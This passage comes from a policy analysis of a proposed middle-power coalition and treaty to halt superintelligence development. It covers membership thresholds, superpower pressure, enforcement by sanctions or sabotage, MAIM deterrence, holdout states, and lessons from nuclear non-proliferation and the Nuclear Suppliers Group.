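| Germany, India, Japan, United Kingdom, France, Italy | 20.1% | 22% | Barely |
| Germany, India, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil | 20.3% | 24% | Barely |
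| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | 7.1% | 3% | No |
| Those four with Germany, India, United Kingdom, France | 21.4% | 23% | Yes |
| Those four with Germany, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, Spain, Australia, Poland | 26.0% | 8% | No |
| The previous twelve with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico | 31% | 21% | Yes |

At least six states are needed, and they only just reach the GDP threshold. Newer IMF estimates put India's GDP lower, at $4.15 trillion, according to Upstox (2026), while Wikipedia's *List of countries by GDP (nominal)* gives a higher world total of $126.3 trillion. On those figures, the coalition would probably need a seventh state.

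India matters more than any other state. It has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so almost any group that includes India and is rich enough is also populous enough. Without India, the nine most populous remaining countries, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Russia, would together only just reach 20 per cent. India has long refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it might not agree to be a founder, although a pact that began without the superpowers might appeal to it more than one they had designed.

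The rule counts output and population but not control of chips. Of the four foreign states on the shortest list of chip suppliers, the first group in the table includes only Japan and the second includes none. Either group could bring the agreement into force while TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix kept supplying American companies. A coalition that included all four states would need at least eight members. But the EU sets import rules jointly for its members, so Germany, France and Italy could hardly restrict foreign AI services without the Netherlands taking part.

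Taiwan would be the hardest of the four to include. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its signing a treaty. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and a similar arrangement might get round the legal difficulty. But Taiwan also relies on American support against China, and joining the agreement would mean defying both governments.

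The eight-member version also gives single states a lot of bargaining power. If any one of Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, France or South Korea stayed out, the others would fall below 20 per cent of world GDP and would have to find a replacement. This is Olson's holdout problem again. A superpower that wanted to stop the agreement from taking effect would only need to persuade one of the six to stay out.

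### The expected tipping point

The researchers expect the coalition to grow once it exists, because each new member enlarges the market that non-members lose access to, which strengthens the incentive to join. Eventually, they think, each superpower would see that it could severely weaken the other by joining, because the last one outside would face economic isolation. If that happened early enough, the rest would follow.

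Rough arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. A coalition with 20 per cent of world GDP would make up about 27 per cent of the economy outside the United States, or 49 per cent if China joined. It would make up about 24 per cent of the economy outside China, or 55 per cent if the United States joined. If one superpower joined, the other would therefore face about twice as much pressure as the first had.

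The first superpower to join would give up its own chance of winning, so joining would appeal most to a state that expected to lose. China, about seven months behind, seems the more likely candidate, and joining would be much safer than attacking the leader, the danger raised in the earlier paper. But the coalition's early members would probably be mostly American allies. If China joined before the United States, they would be enforcing an embargo against the United States alongside China, and some might leave. The politics would be easier if the United States were falling behind, but current trends do not point that way.

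The evidence from game theory is mixed. Roussel and colleagues find that states have more selfish reason to cooperate when the winner's advantage is small and when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Sanctions would help by making victory less profitable. But the case for the coalition rests on the premise that the winner takes everything, and a superpower that believed this would have more reason to race, unless it also feared losing control.

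If neither superpower joins, the members gain very little. They would bear the retaliation, do without some foreign technology, and still face whatever the superpowers built. By the earlier definitions, the founding coalition is neither sufficient nor self-supporting, and its members would be betting that it becomes both.

### Pressure on one member at a time

Acting together spreads the burden of retaliation only if the superpower retaliates against every member. It could instead threaten or reward members separately. A reader on LessWrong raised this objection, pointing out that the United States could make early defection attractive and that China has its own methods. Leicht more bluntly calls the strategy an all-in plan with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", though he credits the researchers with an honest account of what it would take. He thinks governments with such different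 politics would never agree to it.

The United States has many ways to put pressure on a coalition that begins without it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects an American reaction even to a far milder project than a restraint regime, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool their strengths in industrial AI. The United States could impose licence conditions on advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage participation, or apply a trade law that covers semiconductors. Japan's Noetra initiative, which develops models for robots and factories, would be exposed to the licence conditions because it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips. In June 2026, an American directive against foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

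Washington also has leverage through defence. The Strategist's *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it* quotes Elbridge Colby calling access to the American defence industry "a privilege, not a right". The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports his argument in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. He has an interest in saying so, but states' recent behaviour partly supports him. When President Trump imposed sweeping tariffs in 2025, nearly every state negotiated its own deal, often on poor terms.

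Some of the necessary members already have commitments to Washington. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, and Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and it is not publicly known whether officials sent it. A pact to embargo American AI companies would conflict with American expectations much more plainly than that organisation does.

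The United States needs Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory as much as those countries need American chips, so a trade war would hurt both sides. Anger at American pressure could also push middle powers together. At Davos, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to cooperate to protect themselves from predation by the great powers. The Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) also supports cooperation and the use of their leverage, but finds no workable alternative to American leadership for now. Brookings advises them against using their place in the chip industry as leverage. Support for middle-power cooperation therefore does not imply support for this agreement.

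One of the researchers called the objection a good point that the team had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would help while the coalition was large and united. A member stays as long as the penalty for leaving and the benefits of belonging together outweigh the superpower's threats and rewards. But each departure leaves fewer states to penalize the next defector, so the tipping process could also run in reverse.

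The researcher's other argument in the reply is more persuasive. The agreement needs members who are deeply concerned about superintelligence, including the prospect of permanent domination by one superpower. A government that thought even the best outcome would end its country's independence would be hard to bribe, since the reward would be worth little once the superpower had won. The researcher concedes that leaders with more ordinary motives might give in easily. The coalition's strength would then depend much more on its leaders' beliefs than on its penalties.

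### When a superpower expects to win

Sanctions also have to outweigh what a government expects to gain from developing superintelligence. In a 2026 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson suggests that superintelligence might lead to the United States producing 99 per cent of world GDP. It produces about 26 per cent now, so even with no growth in the world economy its income would nearly quadruple. A government that gave itself a 10 per cent chance of this would expect to gain about 29 per cent of its present GDP in every later year. Sanctions that cost it 5 per cent of GDP a year for five years would total 25 per cent of one year's GDP, less than a single year of the expected gain.

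Complete isolation would cost far more than 5 per cent, but a coalition with a fifth of the world economy could not impose it. Not all governments would believe the prize is so large, either. Still, the calculation explains why the researchers emphasise timing so heavily. They accept that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may endure even full economic isolation for a few years in the hope of total victory, and that more extreme measures would then become necessary.

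Withholding chips would be more direct than general sanctions because it would slow AI development itself. But the United States already has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, enough to keep training for years without new imports. The researchers also acknowledge in their earlier paper that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could only delay the superpowers' AI programmes, because the superpowers would probably build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". An embargo would have to bring them to an agreement within that time.

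Asked about the possibility that superintelligence is only two to five years away, the researcher replied that this is why the agreement includes the right of self-defence, and doubted that governments could act quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. In the worst case, economic measures might slow the programmes while middle powers got more serious about military deterrence. The earlier paper is less confident about nuclear deterrence, which it calls "exceedingly shaky" because a threat of nuclear retaliation cannot be increased gradually and the line for triggering it would be vague.

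### Using chips to bargain for access

Davidson proposes that middle powers use much of the same leverage for almost the opposite purpose. He thinks the United States will probably develop superintelligence and leave them far behind. He advises democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep supplying chips and to support American foreign policy, in return for giving their companies and armed forces access to frontier AI on terms comparable to those of American users. If Washington refused, he thinks they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

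Davidson suggests several ways to make the bargain hold. Middle powers could host secure data centres for frontier companies, buy shares in those companies, and adopt their products so widely that cutting off access would be expensive. Later they could demand kill switches on American data centres that would let them destroy the chips if the United States withdrew access. They should also press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack them or violate their sovereignty. He recognises that a binding version would require the United States to hand over power to AI irrevocably, which it might regard as insane, and that outsiders could hardly verify it.

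His plan includes a pause only as a demand to make when the United States is heading for total dominance. He expects Washington might refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control is low. He sees a pause as a stopgap because someone will eventually build superintelligence anyway. One benefit he lists of stronger middle powers is that they could press the superpowers to slow down, but he also warns that more powers could mean more competition, and that alerting them to superintelligence could bring it sooner.

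Davidson's bargain succeeds if the United States builds the technology that a restraint regime would forbid and shares the results. Chip supplies would continue, allied countries would get new data centres, and American companies would gain customers and investors, all of which would probably speed up development. His fallback would be worse for restraint, because selling to China would speed up the second-strongest developer.

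The two plans also need the same states. A government that had promised chips in return for access to the best models could not embargo the United States without losing that access. Washington could also offer a bargain like Davidson's to a wavering member of the coalition. South Korea, for example, might much prefer guaranteed access to the cost of an embargo that could fail. It would refuse the offer only if it feared the finished technology more than being left without it.

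## What members can do about holdout states

Whoever founds a restraint regime, some states will probably refuse to join it, and some members may later leave. The danger from a holdout depends mainly on what it could build without the members' help, so it is useful to separate four kinds:

- States without the means have too few chips and skilled people to train a dangerous model. Most countries are in this position, and a regime survives their refusal for as long as that remains true.
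- Dependent states have enough chips for a dangerous training run but rely on members for replacements, spare parts or the companies that run their data centres. The United Arab Emirates would be one. The regime survives if members use this dependence in time.
- Able and unwilling states could reach the forbidden level before the restraint ended, even if members refused them everything. The United States and China are the only clear cases today. The regime fails unless members can change such a state's mind or disable its projects.
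- Departing members may own many chips, and they know how the others carry out inspections. The regime's survival depends on how much they can take with them.

### The harm from holdouts that build nothing

Some critics object that a halt is pointless while any country stays outside it. MIRI replies by accepting that a pause without worldwide coverage cannot remove all the risk, and describes several harms that non-members could cause without coming close to superintelligence.

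Members have to monitor holdout states. If watching one non-member always costs the same and members split the bill equally, then in a world of 190 states, 10 members would each pay for watching 18 non-members. With 50 members, each would pay for 2.8, and with 100, for 0.9. The earliest members would therefore pay the most. MIRI expects small countries to be the most hesitant, because the cost is large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure.

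Non-members can also harm a regime by hosting a member's secret research or sheltering companies that undercut members' firms. If a non-member finds more efficient training methods, members may have to tighten their own rules. The MIRI draft lets the regime's technical body lower its thresholds for 30 days in an emergency without waiting for the Executive Council.

### What members can offer and refuse

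Under MIRI's proposal, states that join would get access to the members' computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would share the costs of poorer ones and provide technical help, and the founders would do much of the early monitoring. States that stayed out would lose access to chips, chipmaking equipment and some raw materials, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Wider trade sanctions and visa bans could follow.

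These measures work best on dependent states. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Members might not need sanctions against the Emirates at first, because American companies will help run the Abu Dhabi campus and the US government could order them to stop. The offer of computing time is less attractive to a state that already has large data centres, since joining would put its own chips under inspection. It would be worth more to a state with few chips, but such a state is already less dangerous.

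### The steps up to force

Under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything stronger. If these fail, or at once in an emergency, a member may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The member needs credible evidence that a state or group is developing superintelligence or is about to start, and the same rule applies whether or not the target is a member.

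The acting member must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the operation to change a government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the operation afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council acts by unanimous consensus. Apparently only the United States or China could block a finding against itself, which gives smaller states another reason to stay out.

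Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think a clear threat deters better. Members also have to believe it. MIRI warns that if members see a state racing to build superintelligence and doubt they can stop it, those with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race.

### When a member leaves

The MIRI draft aims to disarm any member that withdraws. During its twelve months' notice, the member must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal rules they readily found in earlier treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. The four months' notice that Finke proposes would instead give the remaining members time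 to prepare.

Taken literally, the rule would require Taiwan to give up its advanced chip factories if it withdrew. That would give Taiwan a strong reason not to withdraw, but also not to join in the first place.

A state can also cut short its notice of withdrawal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the notice period when it tried to withdraw in 1993.

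Measures that members install in advance would be harder to evade. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several members renew their licences, and placing data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. They leave these measures out of their draft to keep it minimal. Without such measures, the departure of either superpower would probably end the regime.

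### Deterrence without a treaty

Threats of sabotage might also restrain states that have signed nothing. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival gained overwhelming superiority through AI. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, first covertly and then, if necessary, with physical attacks. If both expect this, neither has much reason to bid for dominance.

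Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, though more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Deterrence still needs at least two capable powers, because nothing would restrain a state that alone could sabotage everyone else's projects. The United States and China would have to be able to sabotage each other's data centres and, between them, everyone else's.

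Critics mainly doubt that states could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that developers will approach this point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, and that the last stage may pass too quickly for a rival to react. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

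Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work with vague limits. For example, no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though no one knows exactly what would provoke retaliation. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because a nationwide blackout would be obvious, while research becomes automated gradually.

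Violations are also difficult to detect, a problem Jason Ross Arnold discusses in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor. Deterrence based on that earlier line would restrain states almost as much as MIRI's treaty.

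Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create such dangers anyway, and that agreed steps and communication would reduce them. That is a fair reply to people who prefer an unrestrained race, but a weaker one to people who prefer a treaty.

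*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a somewhat more hopeful view, since states could deliberately get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects.

Some analysts would rather reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience could ease a rivalry between the superpowers, but it would also make it harder for a coalition to disable a holdout's data centres.

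### How much time sabotage buys

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and an attack on hardware rarely reaches all of it. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11 per cent of its potential targets.

The earlier formula for a holdout with too few chips allows a rough estimate of the delay. If an attack destroys a fraction *f* of the chips and the holdout cannot replace them, better methods have to cut the compute needed by a further factor of 1/(1 − *f*). If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* a year, the added delay in years is

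ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *r*.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if methods improve 3 times a year | Delay if methods improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

A single attack would therefore have to destroy nearly everything to cause a five-year delay, and even that much destruction would not be enough at the faster rate. The delay would be shorter if the state obtained replacement chips, and extending it through repeated attacks would mean a continuing conflict.

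### North Korea

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with a state that pursues a dangerous technology, though their efforts have had mixed results.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have struck Seoul. The United States negotiated instead. In return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors, North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

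In October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718. Later rounds cut off most of the country's legal exports and considerably harmed its people, but North Korea carried out five more tests and now has dozens of warheads. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop it. Sanctions also depend on continued agreement among the great powers. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

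An AI coalition would have one advantage over the countries that tried to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. North Korea could make plutonium with a small reactor and its own uranium, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. This advantage would be weaker against a state that already has the chips it needs.

### Iran

Iran has faced nearly every measure in Article XII. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, and estimates of how long it delayed the programme run from a few months to about two years. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all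 of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. American estimates of the delay caused by the bombing also ranged from a few months to about two years.

The bombing did not settle the matter. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. By mid-November, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had not returned to any site bombed in 2025. Iran had declared the Isfahan plant only the day before the 2025 campaign began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports.

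Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It has been unclear since then what happened to the stockpile. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and its board referred the country to the Security Council in September, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

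As far as outsiders know, Iran still has no nuclear weapon 24 years after its secret enrichment programme became public. It denies wanting one, and nobody can say how much of the delay came from coercion. According to official counts, more than 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel during the 2025 campaign. The strikes also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. The 2015 agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent under inspection, but the United States left it in 2018. Iran declared the agreement over in October 2025, after UN sanctions returned.

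Iran's experience suggests that force works better against large plants than against the small, portable things they produce. Data centres are like the enrichment plants, and a trained model's weights are like the missing uranium. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide, but the weights it produces are easy to copy and move. A strike after training could therefore destroy the data centre without destroying the model.

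### Whether force would be lawful

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a state that never signed an AI treaty could not break it. The promise in Article XII not to treat an attack as aggression would likewise bind only members, and a non-member under attack could still claim a right of self-defence.

The UN Charter prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is clearly about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that may develop later. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat may justify acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that seeking dominance through superintelligence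 could count as an act of war.

Most international lawyers would probably reject both arguments today. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that believed its project was safe would not intend to harm anyone. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had justified as self-defence. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but the fact that states use force to stop weapons programmes does not make it legal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That could happen, but a coalition could not rely on it in its first years.

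The UN Security Council could lawfully impose obligations on holdout states, because its binding decisions apply to all UN members, including those outside a particular treaty. Such a decision needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A regime led by Washington and Beijing could therefore bind every holdout only if the other three permanent members withheld their vetoes, and it could never bind a permanent member that objected. Regime members don't need the council's approval to stop selling chips to holdouts, although trade rules might limit some import bans.

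### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Among the other countries that might be able to train a frontier model by 2029, India, France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. Article XII makes no exception for nuclear-armed states, but bombing a data centre in one of them would risk nuclear war. Cyberattacks would be less provocative and easier to deny, though their effects would probably be temporary.

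Economic pressure has a poor record against nuclear powers too. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests, then lifted most of them in 2001, and India kept its weapons.

India imports its advanced chips, as France and Britain do, so a united group of suppliers could slow all three countries' AI programmes without threatening anybody's territory. Refusing to sell chips would be much less effective against China and the United States, which are also the two states against which force is least usable.

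The danger of frontier AI could make members' threats against a holdout more believable. Leaders who thought a rival's project would probably kill everyone might accept a serious risk of war to stop it. But the holdout's leaders would have to believe that the members held this view, and leaders who shared it would probably not be holding out.

### How many holdouts a coalition could carry

About fifteen countries have their own AI developers or large AI data centres. The other 175 or so lack the means to build frontier AI and could stay out of a halt at first without defeating it, but members would have to pay for monitoring and keep chips from reaching them. Fewer countries could stay out without defeating it as better methods made small clusters more useful.

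For dependent states, the total number of chips outside members' control matters more than the number of holdout governments, because holdouts could pool their chips. About 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, and members would have to track about 97 per cent of them to leave fewer than 100,000 unaccounted for. A coalition could perhaps tolerate several holdouts with a few thousand chips each, but not a single holdout with a gigawatt campus that it could operate alone.

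If one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a long ban on superintelligence could not work with even one holdout state capable of building it. A shorter halt might work despite one such holdout if that state was years behind, had no nuclear weapons and faced repeated disruption. Agreed pacing could work with more holdouts, as long as they stayed below its rising limit on capabilities.

Departures by states with few chips would do little harm. If the United States or China left with its data centres intact, the regime would probably fail within months. If Taiwan or the Netherlands left, the damage would be slower, because other holdouts would gain a supplier.

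## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For half a century, governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with a small supplier club and a universal treaty, the longest record of the two being used together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and all but five of them promise never to acquire a nuclear weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments and now has 48, which agree on the conditions for selling nuclear equipment.

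### The treaty's bargain and its outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of its negotiation, the treaty set 1 January 1967 as the cutoff for recognition as a nuclear state. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons in return for a promise to reduce and eventually eliminate them. Every other member agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Under a system called safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

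Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea withdrew. All of these except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of the treaty's success.

Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not always end a government's interest in the bomb. Romania was a member from the beginning, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, said of nuclear weapons in a private conversation in 1975 that "if we decide to produce them, we will produce them" (Gheorghe 2019, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*).

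The treaty also lets members sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, to non-nuclear states only if inspectors can check the material involved. In 1971 the main exporters formed the Zangger Committee to agree on which goods this rule covered. But the rule did not bind France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty. It also did not require inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, so a buyer outside the treaty could admit inspectors to one plant and keep them out of another.

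### India and the first seven suppliers

Gheorghe shows from archives in several countries that India built up its nuclear programme by letting suppliers compete. When France offered to help build a research reactor in 1951, Indian officials made sure other Western governments heard about it. Britain then supplied a better design in 1955. An Indian visit to Moscow the same year put pressure on Washington. Canada and the United States together supplied a larger reactor, and an American company helped design a plant for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. India refused international inspections of these imports and negotiated looser terms with each seller. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

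A seller that insisted on strict inspections risked losing the contract to one that did not, so the suppliers faced a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's choices also multiply with the number of sellers. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer can choose four competing bidders from ten suppliers in 210 ways. With seven suppliers, it could do so in 35 ways.

India's test persuaded the main suppliers to negotiate. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates their first meeting, in London, to November 1975. Seven countries attended: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They included the countries whose rivalry India had used. France could take part because the group was separate from the treaty. France and West Germany opposed the group at first, but agreed under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

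By Gheorghe's account, the suppliers adopted guidelines in January 1976 and published them in 1978, when fifteen governments had accepted them. The guidelines required buyers to give formal assurances, accept safeguards on listed items and protect those items against theft. Sellers also promised particular caution with reprocessing and enrichment, the two processes that produce bomb material.

South Korea was an early test. It had ordered a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, and American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation and threatened to stop financing South Korea's American reactors, while Canada threatened to withhold its own. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and gave up the effort by 1981. Three suppliers were enough because nobody else was about to sell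 it a reprocessing plant. But South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, and it gave way just as the Group's guidelines were appearing, so the alliance deserves at least as much credit as the Group.

### From seven governments to 48

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) reproduces the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, which gives the date each government joined. These membership totals count Czechoslovakia once and include East Germany until reunification.

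| Date | Participating governments |
|---|---|
| Late 1975 | 7 |
| January 1978 | 15 |
| End of 1990 | 26 |
| End of 2000 | 39 |
| End of 2010 | 46 |
| Since April 2013 | 48 |

Denmark, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg joined the Group between August and November 1984, so it then included every member of the European Community. None of the four was a big seller, but goods moved easily within the Community, so weak export controls in one country could undermine those of the others. The Group later admitted Romania, Argentina, South Africa, South Korea and Brazil, all of which had once sought sensitive technology. China, a nuclear power and a growing exporter, joined in 2004.

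When admitting members, the Group considers whether listed goods pass through a country as well as what the country makes, which helps explain members such as Malta and Cyprus. According to the IAEA circular, most participants import much of their nuclear equipment and lack a complete fuel industry. The number of governments that had to agree to cut off a buyer was therefore always much smaller than the Group's 48 participants.

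The circular describes the Group as inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines remained in force. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released archives to argue that the club of the 1970s was incomplete, and traces the delay in completing it to France.

The Group became active again after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought industrial goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make goods that were covered. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the Group added a second list, of items with both nuclear and ordinary uses. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales of specifically nuclear goods, such as reactors, to states without nuclear weapons. Buyers now had to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, including those they had developed themselves.

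This condition tied the club to the treaty. The treaty's non-nuclear members already had to give inspectors full access, so the condition added nothing to their obligations, while India, Israel and Pakistan lost access to most legal nuclear trade. The condition made treaty membership more valuable, and the suppliers could rely on the IAEA's existing inspectorate. The treaty's members also gave it some legitimacy. A committee at their 1990 conference had recommended it and their 1995 conference endorsed it, so many states outside the Group had approved the Group's most important condition. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to states that pass an international inspection would link a club and a wider agreement in much the same way.

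### What consensus covers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls its members "participating governments" because no treaty created it. It has no secretariat and no general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its documents. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own export laws and decides licence applications itself.

According to its own account in the IAEA circular, the Group takes no collective decisions on licences, which contradicts Gheorghe's description of it as a cartel in which one member's opposition stops a sale. When a participant refuses to sell an item on the second list, it notifies the others, who promise to consult it before approving a similar sale. Changes in the rules, exemptions and new participants require consensus, so a single government can block them, but it cannot prevent another member from selling.

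### A. Q. Khan's network

Pakistan got around the Nuclear Suppliers Group by copying technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. He took designs for enrichment centrifuges back to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts from European firms. Those firms' governments had accepted the group's guidelines by 1978, but many of the parts were not on its control list. Pakistan could build a bomb by the late 1980s.

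Khan and his associates then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network used engineers, businessmen and workshops in several countries, including Switzerland, Germany and Turkey, and a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Group. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistani officials blamed Khan and his circle, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government had shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

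Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as evidence of how well the Group worked, since they could get this technology only from a supplier outside it. That reading is generous, because one outside supplier was enough to help one state towards a uranium bomb and bring another close to being able to build one. Counting member governments can also mislead, because companies or individuals in the Netherlands, West Germany and Switzerland helped the trade while those countries were participants. In 2004 the Group adopted a "catch-all" rule that lets governments block exports of unlisted goods if a buyer may want them for a weapon.

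An AI chip club would be less exposed to copying, because ordinary workshops could not make an advanced chip even from stolen designs.

### China, Pakistan and the exemption for India

Pakistan does not accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, so under the 1992 rule no participant should sell it a new reactor. China has supplied several since joining the Group in 2004. It has argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covers the sales. Inspectors have access to these reactors but not to Pakistan's military plants. Other participants have objected, but the Group has no penalty for a member that interprets the rules in its own favour.

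The United States openly asked for an exception. In 2005 it agreed with India to resume civilian nuclear trade, which required the Group to waive full-scope safeguards for the country whose test had led to the Group's creation. The Group granted the waiver in September 2008. India had separated its civilian plants from its military ones, agreed to inspections of the civilian ones, committed to follow the Group's export rules and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other smaller states resisted before giving way to American pressure.

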